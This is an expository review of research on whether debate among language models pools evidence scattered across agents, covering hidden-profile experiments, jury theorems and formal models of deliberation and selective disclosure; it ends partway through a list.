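# Does structured debate among language models pool dispersed evidence reliably?

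## Dispersed evidence and two kinds of debate among language models

Structured debate is a family of methods in which several language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) exchange answers or arguments before a vote, a consensus or a judge settles the question. Developers expect a group of models to bring more information to a decision than one model could. To do so, the group has to use evidence scattered among its members. Groups of people often fail at this, and researchers disagree about whether debate helps groups of models do better.

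*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions for testing how well models pool what they know. In one of them, four agents (running copies of a model, each with its own instructions and information) have to decide where to evacuate. All four know the same seven facts, and each knows one more fact that the others don't.

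| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge over the river leads there. Its hotels are ready, with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream will release water in a minute. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. The town offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading to the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire blocks the supply truck. |
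| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. The school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

North Hill looks like the worst choice based on the facts every agent has. The private facts change that, but only when combined in pairs. A high river is a weak reason to avoid the bridge until someone adds that a dam is about to release water into it. A truck heading to the tunnel and a fire in front of a truck each mean little alone, but together they place the fire on the road to East Town. Once all four agents have spoken, the bridge and the tunnel are ruled out, and only the driveway to North Hill remains.

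Each fact in the table is a *source*, meaning an item of evidence (a fact, an argument or an observation) that an agent may or may not hold. Each agent starts with eight of the eleven sources and isn't told that the agents' information differs. The four private sources are *dispersed evidence*, which the group has collectively but not every member has. A task is a *hidden profile* when the evidence everyone holds favours a wrong option, but pooling the private evidence reveals the right one. If every agent starts with all eleven sources, the same task becomes a *full profile*, the benchmark for distinguishing a failure to pool evidence from a failure to reason.

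Li and colleagues also tried three such tasks on 96 people, who had fifteen minutes to chat in groups of four and earned a dollar for a correct answer. With dispersed evidence, 12.5% of people chose correctly before the chat and 38.5% after it. With the full profile, 60.4% chose correctly, so the chat closed a little over half of the gap. Because about four in ten people answered incorrectly even with all the facts, a raw failure rate would exaggerate how much dispersing the evidence reduced accuracy.

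### Hidden profiles in human groups

These tasks descend from an experiment by the psychologists Stasser and Titus (1985), reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four university students chose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral; B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In 18 groups every member read all of these points, and 83% of those groups chose A. In 38 other groups each member read only two of A's good points and all four of his bad ones, along with a more flattering selection about a rival. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the four members together held every fact and the instructions warned them that others might know things they did not.

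If anything, discussion slightly reduced support for A. In the two versions of the experiment with dispersed facts, 25% and 21% of members preferred A before talking, and 20% and 17% afterwards. Initial support predicted the outcome far better than the pooled evidence did, with 52 of 56 groups across all conditions choosing a candidate who had started with the most support or had tied for it. The seven groups that chose A despite dispersed facts each happened to contain at least two members who preferred him from the start. A was the "right" choice only in the sense that the total evidence favoured him, whereas the evacuation task has an answer that anyone can check.

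Stasser and Titus attribute the result to which facts people mention. People in a discussion don't mention everything they know, so a fact is more likely to come up when more of them know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that one person knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a chance of 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

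*Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2004) adds two social causes: people withhold what they know out of deference to what others have announced or for fear of disapproval. Language models may have no counterpart to fear of disapproval, but the sampling arithmetic applies to any speakers who mention only part of the information they have. Conflicting aims don't seem to be the main problem either. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but most groups still picked the inferior option.

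Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis covered 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of that time on what everyone already knew. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of their discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

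### Remedies tested on people

Of the remedies researchers have tried on people, disagreement has the best support. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four alternatives and concluded that dissent before the discussion leads to better decisions. The 1985 experiment gives some reason for caution. In one version, Stasser and Titus split each group between two wrong answers, B and C, expecting the conflict to bring out the merits of A, the right answer. Those groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups in which everyone's facts favoured B, a difference small enough to be chance.

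Formal advocacy is more like debate. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups using an advocacy procedure brought up more shared facts and more unshared ones than groups in free discussion. Bringing up more facts does not necessarily lead to a better choice, however.

There is less support for assigned expertise, where each member is openly responsible for one part of the evidence. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary that draws on work by Wittenbaum and colleagues from 2004, recommends making members aware of one another. Announcing who is expert in what would do this. The summary also reports that people mention more of what only they know when told to recall the relevant information before the meeting.

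Delphi is the best-known structured alternative to a meeting. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which anonymous panellists each give a judgment, a facilitator sends back a summary, and the panellists answer again until their answers stop changing. Anonymity should weaken the pressure to conform, and Sunstein similarly suggests that people state their beliefs anonymously before deliberating. But the summary may be only a mean or a median. In the evacuation task, if the feedback contained only votes, four people who lean the wrong way would learn only that the others lean the same way. Delphi can help with a hidden profile only if the panellists share their reasons as well as their answers. Bolger and colleagues' experiment concerned forecasting, so it offers no direct evidence on this point.

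### Two formats and two kinds of overlap

"Debate" can refer to two different arrangements of language models. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers or reasons, answer again, and settle on a final answer by vote or consensus. Four models facing the evacuation task would each name a destination, see what the other three chose and why, reconsider, and vote. The discussions in HiddenBench are similar, with agents taking turns to say a sentence or two and voting after a set number of rounds.

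In *judged debate*, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, either a human or a model, decides between them. One model would argue for North Hill and the other for East Town, and the judge might know nothing about bridges or tunnels except what the two models said. Each debater keeps to its side whatever the other says, so the outcome depends on what the debaters choose to bring up and how well the judge weighs it. In multi-agent debate, every participant can change its answer, and no outsider checks whether the change is an improvement.

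Both formats work less well when the participants are too alike, in either of two ways. *Evidence overlap* is the extent to which agents start with the same sources. It is high in the evacuation task, where any two agents share seven of their eight sources. *Model overlap* is the extent to which agents share training data, architecture or weights, and so tend to make the same mistakes. If four copies of one model each had all eleven facts and all failed to infer that the fire closes the road to East Town, they would be making a *shared error*, a wrong answer that several agents give for the same reason. More disclosure would not correct it, because each copy already has every fact. Conversely, a model from a different developer would still lack the fact about the dam unless someone supplied it.

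The distinction has a counterpart in voting theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists shared evidence and shared ways of seeing a problem (a common language, concepts or method) as separate causes of voters being right or wrong together, even when no voter influences another.

### Why a vote can fail on a hidden profile

Voting needs no discussion at all, which makes it the natural thing to compare debate with. Suppose five voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

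P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

At *p* = 0.6 the three terms are about 35%, 26% and 8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time, more often than any single voter. At *p* = 0.2 they are about 5%, 0.6% and 0.03%, so the majority is right about 6% of the time, much less often than any single voter. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters are independent, equally competent and more likely right than wrong, a larger (odd) group is more likely to be right, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. By symmetry, if voters are more likely wrong than right, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches certainty as the group grows.

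A hidden profile puts voters in the second case, and HiddenBench does so by design. Li and colleagues kept a machine-generated task only if agents without discussion chose correctly at most 20% of the time with their own evidence, and at least 80% of the time with the full profile. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses a jury example to show that weighting votes by confidence does not solve this problem. Three jurors all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others lack. Each juror therefore has two facts for guilt and one against, and votes guilty. Their combined evidence favors acquittal by three facts to two, but no voting rule can recover that balance from three guilty votes alone.

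Real voters with common evidence are also not independent. If all five always err together, the majority is right exactly as often as a single voter, which is 60% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Correlation thus takes away the benefit of voting when voters are competent and reduces the harm when they are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes look independent only once we hold fixed whatever the voters have in common, including their evidence, but in some cases that evidence will be misleading, and then the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. The seven common facts about the evacuation are misleading in this way. Averaging works well when errors scatter. Sunstein recalls the 797 visitors to an English fair whose guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound short of the truth. But a hidden profile pushes everyone's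 errors in the same direction, so averaging does not cancel them.

The private facts have to be shared somehow, and the dispute is over whether debate among models achieves this with acceptable drawbacks. The case for deliberation starts from a formal theorem about group decisions by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which shows that talking reduces one form of evidence neglect as long as nobody loses evidence in the process. Defenders of voting reply that debate leaves accuracy unchanged on average and that any gain comes from the final vote. Critics of debate go further, arguing that models with the same weaknesses talk one another into shared errors. Five questions divide these positions. Do models disclose the evidence that only they hold? (On HiddenBench they often do not.) Can exchanging conclusions replace exchanging evidence? Does the overlap that matters lie in the evidence or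 in the models? Do models keep and use the evidence they hear? When a judge decides, does the judge correct the debaters' errors or share them?

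## The case for deliberation: a theorem on pooling evidence

In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) make the formal argument for letting a group talk before it votes. They had juries, legislatures and electorates in mind rather than language models, but their model assumes little about who is talking. It treats discussion purely as members sharing sources of evidence and absorbing those that others share. Members don't always share or absorb a source, because they choose not to, try and fail, or are unable to.

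### The model

A group chooses between two options, +1 and −1. One is correct, and the two are equally likely to be the correct one. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the correct option the *state*.

Each source has one number as its evidence. The number's sign shows which option it supports, +1 or −1, and its size shows how strongly. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on the correct option, with standard deviation σ, and the sources' errors are independent of one another. With σ = 2, the value in the simulations, a single source supports the correct option about 69% of the time.

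A member's *source set* is the set of sources that member holds, and the *access probability* is the chance that a given member holds a given source. Each member adds up the numbers in their source set and votes for +1 if the sum is positive, for −1 if it is negative, and for neither if it is zero. The majority vote ignores the sizes of the sums. *Competence* is the probability that a member, or the majority, is right.

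Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, with the same evidence, no other method does better than adding up the values. For each source, we can take the ratio of how likely its value *e* is if +1 is correct to how likely it is if −1 is correct. The logarithm of this ratio is 2*e*/σ², which is proportional to *e*. Because the sources are independent, the logarithms add, and their sum is positive exactly when +1 is more probable. For example, if σ = 2, a total value of +1.5 gives log odds of 0.75, or a 68% probability that +1 is correct.

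This model assumes that group members always reason well from the evidence they hold. When a vote goes wrong, either the evidence was misleading or the group made poor use of evidence scattered among its members. Li and colleagues, by contrast, have to measure reasoning errors separately, by giving agents the full profile.

Discussion has two steps. First, each member shares each source they hold with some *sharing probability*. Then each member absorbs, with some *absorbing probability*, each shared source they lack. Both probabilities can vary by member and by source, since a statistic may be easier to pass on than an intricate argument. Members keep all the sources they held before the discussion.

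Two benchmarks measure how well the group has done. The *efficient opinion* is the option supported by the combined evidence from every source that at least one member holds. The *ideal opinion* also takes into account sources that no member holds. Either can be wrong if the evidence is misleading.

### Three ways for a vote to waste evidence

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate the model with three voters and three sources. Voter 1 holds s₁, voter 2 holds s₁ and s₂, and voter 3 holds s₃. Suppose s₁, s₂ and s₃ have the values −1, +0.5 and +2, and the correct answer is +1. During the discussion, voter 1 learns s₂, and voters 2 and 3 end up with all three sources.

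| Voter | Sources before | Sum | Vote | Sources after | Sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₁ | −1 | −1 | s₁, s₂ | −0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | s₁, s₂ | −0.5 | −1 | s₁, s₂, s₃ | +1.5 | +1 |
| 3 | s₃ | +2 | +1 | s₁, s₂, s₃ | +1.5 | +1 |

The three sources add up to +1.5, so the efficient opinion is +1. The group votes two to one for −1 before the discussion and two to one for +1 afterwards. The discussion corrects the outcome even though voter 1 never learns of s₃ and still votes for −1.

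One problem with the first vote is *overcounting*, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call Failure 1. A source has more influence when more voters hold it. Here s₁ sways two votes, while s₃, which is twice as strong, sways one. Without s₁, voter 2 would have chosen +1 and the majority would have been right. The three jurors in the previous section have the same problem, because the two incriminating facts sway all three votes.

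Failure 2 is *neglecting evidential inequality*. Voter 3's sum of +2 counts no more than voter 2's −0.5, because each has one vote. Weighting the votes by the sums behind them would give −1 − 0.5 + 2 = +0.5, the right answer. Weighting would not help the jurors, whose evidence is equally strong.

Failure 3 is *neglected complementarity*, missing information that sources provide only in combination. It does not occur in the example, where the numbers simply add. It would occur if s₁ and s₃ together provided information that neither provided alone, because no voter has both before the discussion.

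Either overcounting or inequality alone can make a vote go wrong. Suppose one voter holds a source worth −2 and another worth +1, and everyone else holds only the +1. Each voter's evidence sums to −1 or +1, so all voters have equally strong evidence. Counting each source once, the total is −1, but the majority does not choose −1 because the +1 is more widespread. Now suppose three voters each hold a different source, worth +1, +1 and −3. No source is overcounted, but the majority votes for +1 against a total of −1 because the third voter's stronger evidence counts as only one vote.

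Dietrich and Spiekermann measure these two failures with two indices. *Spread imbalance* is the difference between two sources' numbers of holders, divided by the average number of holders and averaged over all pairs of sources. *Interpersonal imbalance* is calculated the same way from the strength of the voters' evidence. In the three-voter example, the discussion lowers spread imbalance from 0.44 to 0.27 and interpersonal imbalance from 0.84 to 0.67.

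More oddly, a majority can turn against an answer when the total support for it increases. If the same voters keep their initial source sets but the sources have values +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, the total is +0.5, and voters 1 and 2 carry the vote for +1. With the original values, the total support for +1 is three times as large, at +1.5, but the majority votes for −1.

Dietrich and Spiekermann call a voting rule *epistemically monotonic* if stronger evidence for an option never turns the outcome against it. Majority rule fails this test, even if every source keeps its value and only who holds which sources changes. Suppose all three voters hold sources worth +1, −0.5 and −0.4. Each voter's evidence sums to +0.1, so everyone votes for option +1. Now suppose nobody holds the −0.4 source, one voter holds only the +1 source, and the other two hold only the −0.5 source. Counting each source once,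 the group's evidence now favours option +1 more strongly, with a sum of +0.5, but the majority votes for option −1.

Whenever such a reversal occurs, the vote goes against the group's own evidence in at least one of the two situations. Reversals are not rare. With five sources, whenever the spread imbalance is 1.45 or more, some change in the sources' values would produce a reversal. Giving more evidence to a group that votes is therefore not automatically safe.

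### Two jury theorems

In Condorcet's theorem, a growing majority approaches certainty. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model it cannot, because a large group still has only the evidence that exists. Someone who held every source would be right with probability

p(ideal) = Φ(√|S| / σ)

where |S| is the number of sources and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With five sources and σ = 2, this is about 87%. No number of voters and no amount of talk can raise a group above it.

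The first theorem concerns a group that votes without talking. The group's majority never does better than the ideal opinion, and it does worse if there is a source that no member is certain to hold. As the group grows, the majority approaches the ideal if each member's probability of holding each source exceeds 2^(−1/|S|) by some fixed margin. At exactly that probability, a member has an even chance of holding all the sources. Above it, most members of a large group hold all of them and so vote for the ideal opinion.

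That condition is very demanding. With five sources, each member must have a probability above 87% of holding each source. With eleven sources, as in the evacuation task, the threshold is 94%.

The second theorem adds discussion. The ceiling is unchanged, but the condition for approaching it is weaker, because each member can obtain a source either at the start or from someone else. The probability of doing neither is (1 − access) × (1 − absorbing), and it must stay some fixed margin below 1 − 2^(−1/|S|), which is about 13% for five sources. The probability that a member holds and shares a given source must also not shrink to zero as the group grows.

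Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example with five sources, an access probability of 0.2, a sharing probability of 0.5 and an absorbing probability of 0.85. Before any discussion, a member holds all five sources with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Each member shares a given source with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so in a group of fifty the chance that at least one member shares it is more than 99%. After discussion, a member still lacks that source with probability of about 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, and holds all five with probability 0.88⁵, or about 53%. Because this is more than half, most members of a sufficiently large group will almost certainly hold all five sources.

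Both theorems are limit results, so neither shows that four or five agents will vote better after talking. The second also assumes that members absorb sources independently of one another, which copies of a single language model may not do. If all the copies fail to absorb the same argument, enlarging the group will not produce the well-informed majority that the theorem requires.

### What talk can add and what it cannot

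The distance between the ideal and the actual majority splits into two parts:

p(ideal) − p(majority) = [p(efficient) − p(majority)] + [p(ideal) − p(efficient)]

Dietrich and Spiekermann call the first bracket the *efficiency gap*, the accuracy the group loses by poorly using evidence its members already hold. The second bracket is the *information gap*, the accuracy the group loses because there are sources that no member holds.

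Discussion can close the efficiency gap but cannot narrow the information gap, because it only spreads sources that some members already hold. Recruiting more members can narrow the information gap quickly. With five sources, σ = 2 and an access probability of 0.2, the gap is about 38 percentage points for one person working alone, partly because that person has no sources, and therefore no opinion, a third of the time. For nine people it is about 2 points. Recruitment alone still leaves the sources scattered among members. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulation with the same settings, the efficiency gap persists at every group size without discussion but disappears in very large groups with discussion.

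In the evacuation task, the four agents hold all eleven facts between them, so their shortfall comes from poor pooling and poor reasoning, not from missing information. By contrast, several copies of a model that start with the same documents have no dispersed evidence to pool, and any source missing from the documents is missing for all of them.

Discussion sometimes leads people to an argument that none of them had before. Dietrich and Spiekermann extend their model to allow for this exception, in which discussion can also narrow the information gap.

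### What monotonic deliberation guarantees

In the model so far, sources are independent and their numbers are added together. This doesn't cover the evacuation task, where a high river and a dam release are strong evidence only in combination. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore generalize the model so that sources can depend on one another and members can combine them in any way.

They adapt an example from work by Barelli and colleagues. Voters have to decide whether to select a political candidate, and agree that they should do so only if the candidate is a moderate. Each voter has one noisy signal of the candidate's position. One voter's signal places the candidate far to the left and another's far to the right, so each votes to reject. But the average of the two signals is near the centre, which favours selection.

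In the general definition, the information in a set of sources is the same log ratio as before: the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the set's contents if +1 is correct and their probability if −1 is correct. The set is *complementary* if this log ratio differs from the sum of its sources' individual log ratios. Suppose two messages are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they match 90% of the time if +1 is correct and 10% of the time if −1 is correct. Either message alone has a log ratio of 0, so it gives no evidence about which answer is correct. A matching pair is nine times as likely under +1, which gives a log ratio of about 2.2.

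A set of sources is *dispersed* if the group holds all of it between its members but at least one member lacks part of it. Failure 3 occurs over a set that is both complementary and dispersed. (A technical condition excludes sets that are complementary only because a smaller set inside them is.)

Deliberation is *monotonic* if no member ends with fewer sources than they began with, and in this model of discussion it always is. This property is unrelated to epistemic monotonicity, which concerns how a voting rule responds to evidence and which majority rule lacks.

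The central result, Proposition 5, is that monotonic deliberation never creates neglected complementarity over evidence the group already had. The proof starts with any set of sources over which Failure 3 occurs after the discussion, where the group's members together held the whole set beforehand.

1. Whether the sources are complementary depends on the evidence and not on who holds it, so they were complementary beforehand too.
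2. After the discussion, some member lacks at least one source in the set. That member has lost nothing, so they lacked it beforehand as well.
3. The set was therefore complementary and dispersed before anyone spoke, which means that Failure 3 was already there.

The proof does not depend on how much the members' evidence overlaps. They can start with nearly the same sources, as in the evacuation task, or with none in common. The result also holds if they talk in subgroups or share only what suits them. It assumes only that nobody loses a source, and language models may not meet that assumption.

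The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe monotonic deliberation as reducing Failure 3, but a meeting in which nobody speaks is also monotonic and leaves Failure 3 unchanged. The definition of Failure 3 is also all-or-nothing. If s₁ and s₃ in the three-voter example were complementary, Failure 3 would still occur over them after the discussion because voter 1 lacks s₃, even though the other two voters could now use the combination. The result also covers only what members hold, so an agent that knows about both the river and the dam may still fail to connect them. Discovery adds a further complication because a new argument may complement old ones that not everybody has, though the group could hardly have used that combination before anyone thought of the argument.

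Most importantly, the proposition does not imply that the majority becomes more accurate. Suppose the correct option is +1, and three voters hold one source each, worth +1, +1 and −1.5. They vote two to one for +1, which the total of +0.5 also favors. Then the third voter shares the −1.5 source, the others absorb it, and no other source is shared. The voters' sums are now −0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the group votes unanimously for the wrong option. This happens even though no voter lost a source and the example involves no complementarity.

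### How talk can make a vote worse

To find out when discussion helps, Dietrich and Spiekermann simulated groups of nine members with five sources and σ = 2, running each scenario a million times. They began with cases in which the probabilities were the same for every member and source, and members shared a good deal. Discussion raised the majority's accuracy in all these cases and reduced the inequality between members. In one, it also increased overcounting, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

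Outside these baseline cases they found four basic ways for discussion to lower accuracy.

| Harmful type | Simulated case | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Members' evidence does not overlap | Nine members hold one source each, with nine sources in all | The sources that come up gain influence over those that stay private |
| Members share little but absorb well | Everyone shares each source with probability 0.1 | Very few sources come up, and most members take them in |
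| Some sources are far easier to share | Sharing probabilities differ between sources | One source or a few dominate the discussion |
| Some sources are far easier to absorb | Absorbing probabilities differ between sources | Members pick up one source or a few and miss the rest |

In all four simulated cases, the majority became less accurate and the spread imbalance rose. Overcounting caused the damage each time, not inequality. No one lost a source in any of the cases, so monotonic deliberation does not protect a group against any of these harms.

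Talk can hurt a group whose members have no evidence in common, even though they have the most to tell one another. Voting works best in this situation, which Condorcet's theorem implicitly assumes. Each member is right 69% of the time and errs independently, and no source has more influence than another. The formula for a majority vote then gives the group an accuracy of about 89% before anyone speaks. The ideal for nine sources is 93%, so discussion can add at most about four percentage points.

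Now suppose that five of the nine members reveal their sources, and everyone takes them into account. Those five then hold the same five sources and nothing else, so they all vote the same way and form a majority. The group is therefore right as often as one person with five sources, which is 87% of the time, and the evidence of the four silent members has no effect on the result. Each member is now right at least 87% of the time, up from 69%, but the group has become slightly less accurate.

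With perfect absorption, discussion beats a silent vote only if at least seven of the nine members speak. An earlier version of the work, the talk slides *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022), gave the sharing probability in this scenario as one half. At that rate, seven or more members speak only about 9% of the time. If everyone is nearly certain to share and absorb, discussion helps again, because everyone ends up with nearly all the evidence.

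When members share little, fewer sources reach the whole group. If three members hold a source and each shares it with probability 0.1, it has a 27% chance of coming up, so on average only one or two of five such sources would be shared. Dietrich and Spiekermann show a case in which the only source shared is misleading. Every member absorbs it, and a correct majority becomes incorrect, even though the group's total evidence supported the right answer.

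The 2022 slides list a fifth harmful type, in which one member shares everything and the others share nothing. The final paper does not list it separately, but it fits among the cases where many members share little. The harm again comes from overcounting.

Overcounting tends to reinforce itself. A source that more members hold is more likely to come up, by the same arithmetic that Stasser and Titus used, and so it gains still more holders. This effect is limited, because once most members hold a source, few are left to learn it. Inequality does not tend to grow in this way, since discussion usually lets less informed members catch up. Dietrich and Spiekermann found rare scenarios in which inequality grew, but accuracy fell only when overcounting grew too.

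These results are all averages over every combination of evidence the group might have received, including many in which a silent vote would have been right. HiddenBench tasks, by contrast, are designed so that a silent vote usually fails, so discussion can correct many wrong answers and has few right ones to overturn. A format that raises accuracy on HiddenBench could still lower it on an ordinary mix of questions.

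### The advice to share widely and evenly

Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that deliberation be participatory and neutral. It is *participatory* if every member shares a substantial part of their evidence, for example with an average sharing probability above 0.5. It is *neutral* if the sharing and absorbing probabilities are the same for every source, so that no piece of evidence has an advantage. The probabilities don't have to be the same for every member (*equal* deliberation), so some members may speak or listen more than others, provided that everyone contributes enough.

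For language models, the advice would favour having every agent list all its facts before any agent argues for an answer. This would address the low and uneven sharing of facts in the harmful cases. Uneven absorption would be harder to prevent, because an agent may still absorb a simple fact more readily than a complicated one.

The advice rests on Dietrich and Spiekermann's conjecture that participatory and neutral deliberation improves a group's accuracy from any plausible starting point. They support it with simulations rather than a proof. They report results only for groups of nine members and, except in the no-overlap case, five sources. They say they found no new types of harm in unpublished runs with other values.

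The word "plausible" excludes some artificial cases. If everyone already holds the same sources, discussion changes nothing. Or suppose two of nine members hold all the group's evidence and the other seven hold none. Without discussion, the seven abstain and the two decide efficiently. If the two share their evidence first, the seven may absorb only part of it and outvote them. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this case highly artificial, but it resembles a group in which one or two models have searched the relevant documents and the rest have not. However, a language model without evidence may vote instead of abstaining, which would make discussion more useful.

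A larger gap in the argument is that the jury theorems, the simulations and the conjecture all concern independent sources whose values add, a setting where neglected complementarity cannot occur. Proposition 5 covers complementary facts, such as the river and the dam, but it is not a result about accuracy. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore have no theorem showing that discussion makes a majority more accurate on a task like the evacuation, even if every agent shares freely, forgets nothing and reasons perfectly.

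The simulations also don't cover advocacy. A debater with an assigned side has reason to share the sources that favour it and withhold the rest. Dietrich and Spiekermann's general model allows for such selective sharing, and Proposition 5 still applies as long as nobody loses evidence. But the simulated members share a source with the same probability whichever option it supports, so the results don't show how accurate a group would be after listening to two advocates.

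## When debaters disclose only the evidence on their own side

People have most reason to bring up the facts on their own side when the group is leaning the other way. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) model deliberation among agents who behave this way. The agents are honest and want the group to decide correctly. They share selectively only to correct what they take to be the group's mistake.

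### A correct majority that talks itself out of the answer

The group chooses between options A and B. Of the *m* items of evidence, ℓ favour A and the other *m* − ℓ favour B. All items count equally, and A is the right answer because more items favour it. An agent who held every item would therefore always be right, whereas in Dietrich and Spiekermann's share-and-absorb model such an agent can still be wrong.

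Before the debate starts, each agent independently draws *k* of the *m* items at random, so two agents may hold the same item. Each agent votes for the option with more support among its own items and abstains if support is equal.

Deliberation then proceeds in rounds. Each agent that voted against the group's choice discloses all the items it holds for its own option that aren't already public. Agents that agree with the group disclose nothing. All the agents then take the new items into account and vote again. The process ends when no one dissents or the dissenters have no more items to disclose.

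In Bauer and Haret's example there are five items for A and four for B, and three agents draw three items each.

| Agent | Items at the start | Vote | Items after one round | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
| 2 | 2 for A, 1 for B | A | 2 for A, 3 for B | B |
| 3 | 1 for A, 2 for B | B | 1 for A, 2 for B | B |

Agent 3 is outvoted and discloses two items for B, which are enough to switch Agents 1 and 2 to B. Agents 1 and 2 never shared their evidence for A with each other, because A was winning. The vote is now unanimous for B, so no agent discloses any more evidence and the mistake is permanent.

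No agent lost any evidence, so the deliberation was monotonic. The damage came from overcounting, since all three agents now hold agent 3's two items. If no two agents started with the same item, the group held nine different items, five for A and four for B. In that case, all three agents would have voted for A if agents 1 and 2 had disclosed their items for A in the same round.

### The theorem for large groups

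One example shows only that this can happen. To find out how likely it is, Bauer and Haret prove a theorem about what happens as the group grows. They assume that *k* is odd, which rules out ties in the first vote.

1. **The first vote is correct.** Because A has more items, each agent is more likely than not to draw more evidence for A. As in Condorcet's theorem, a large enough majority is almost certain to choose A.
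2. **The minority discloses.** In a large group, the agents who voted for B almost certainly hold every item for B between them. Once they disclose, everyone knows all *m* − ℓ of these items. An agent goes on supporting A only if it drew more than *m* − ℓ items for A.
3. **A's remaining supporters disclose.** If the majority has switched to B but some agents still support A, those agents are now the dissenters. In a large group they hold every item for A between them. After they disclose, everyone has all the evidence and votes for A.

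The number of items each agent draws determines how far this sequence runs. On average, an agent draws *k*ℓ/*m* items for A and, in the second step, weighs them against *m* − ℓ items for B. The table gives the exact conditions and illustrates them with Bauer and Haret's case of 60 items for A and 40 for B.

| Condition on *k* | Odd values in the 60–40 case | Choice of a large group |
|---|---|---|
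| *k* ≤ *m* − ℓ | 39 or fewer | A, then B permanently |
| *m* − ℓ < *k* < *m*(*m* − ℓ − 1)/ℓ | 41 to 63 | A, then B, then A |
| *m*(*m* − ℓ + 1)/ℓ < *k* < 2(*m* − ℓ) | 69 to 79 | A before and after discussion |
| *k* ≥ 2(*m* − ℓ) | 81 or more | A, with no dissent |

The theorem leaves out 65 and 67, where ties are too common for its bounds to settle the vote after the first round.

Discussion does the most harm when *k* is 39 or fewer. No agent can then have more than 39 items for A, so the 40 for B outweigh any agent's evidence for A. Everyone ends up supporting B, and no one has a reason to disclose the evidence for A. Discussion therefore turns a large group from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. Bauer and Haret suspect that this case is more realistic than the others. If the two options are nearly equal, agents can avoid this case only by finding almost half of all the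 evidence before the discussion starts.

The recovery also depends on the size of the group. If each agent in the earlier example draws five of the nine items, the theorem predicts a reversal followed by a recovery. But once all four items for B are public, an agent still supports A only if it drew all five items for A, a 1 in 126 chance. A group of 100 has about a 55% chance of including such an agent, and a group of four has about a 3% chance. Developers usually run debates with a handful of agents, so they can take little reassurance from a result that holds as the group grows very large.

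### Why it can help to start behind

Bauer and Haret then ask whether a group can do better when *k* is small. In these simulations, some evidence is more *salient*, meaning that agents are more likely to draw it. A factor *s* between 0 and 1 gives each item for A a weight of *s*/ℓ and each item for B a weight of (1 − *s*)/(*m* − ℓ). When *s* = ℓ/*m*, all items are equally salient.

At that point accuracy is close to zero, as the theorem predicts. It is high when *s* is above about 0.8, because nearly everyone finds evidence for A and the group agrees from the start. But accuracy has a second peak between about 0.3 and 0.5, where the evidence for A is somewhat *harder* to find. A then starts with a minority of supporters, who disclose what they have and usually win in the first round. Below about 0.2, so few agents find evidence for A that it has no supporters.

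The disclosure rule thus favours an option that starts behind, as long as someone supports it. In a hidden profile the right option starts behind, but it may have no supporters. The three jurors from the first section all vote guilty, so the deliberation ends immediately and nobody mentions an exonerating fact. This fits what Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, that groups handle hidden profiles better when their members disagree beforehand.

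### Disclosing one item at a time

Ding and Pivato (2021), in *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, attribute one-sided disclosure to the effort of explaining evidence. An item of evidence may be a long argument, so agents explain it only to persuade a group that disagrees with them. Undecided agents may also speak up once the group has taken a side. Each agent discloses one item at a time, and every item has the same probability, above one half, of pointing to the correct option. Ding and Pivato compare the group's decision with the one it would make if everyone disclosed all their evidence.

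Small differences in timing have large effects. In the *serial* protocol, one agent discloses an item and everyone takes it into account before the next agent speaks. Ding and Pivato prove that the group then always reaches the full-disclosure decision under three conditions:

- No two agents hold the same item.
- At least one agent's private evidence is evenly balanced at the start.
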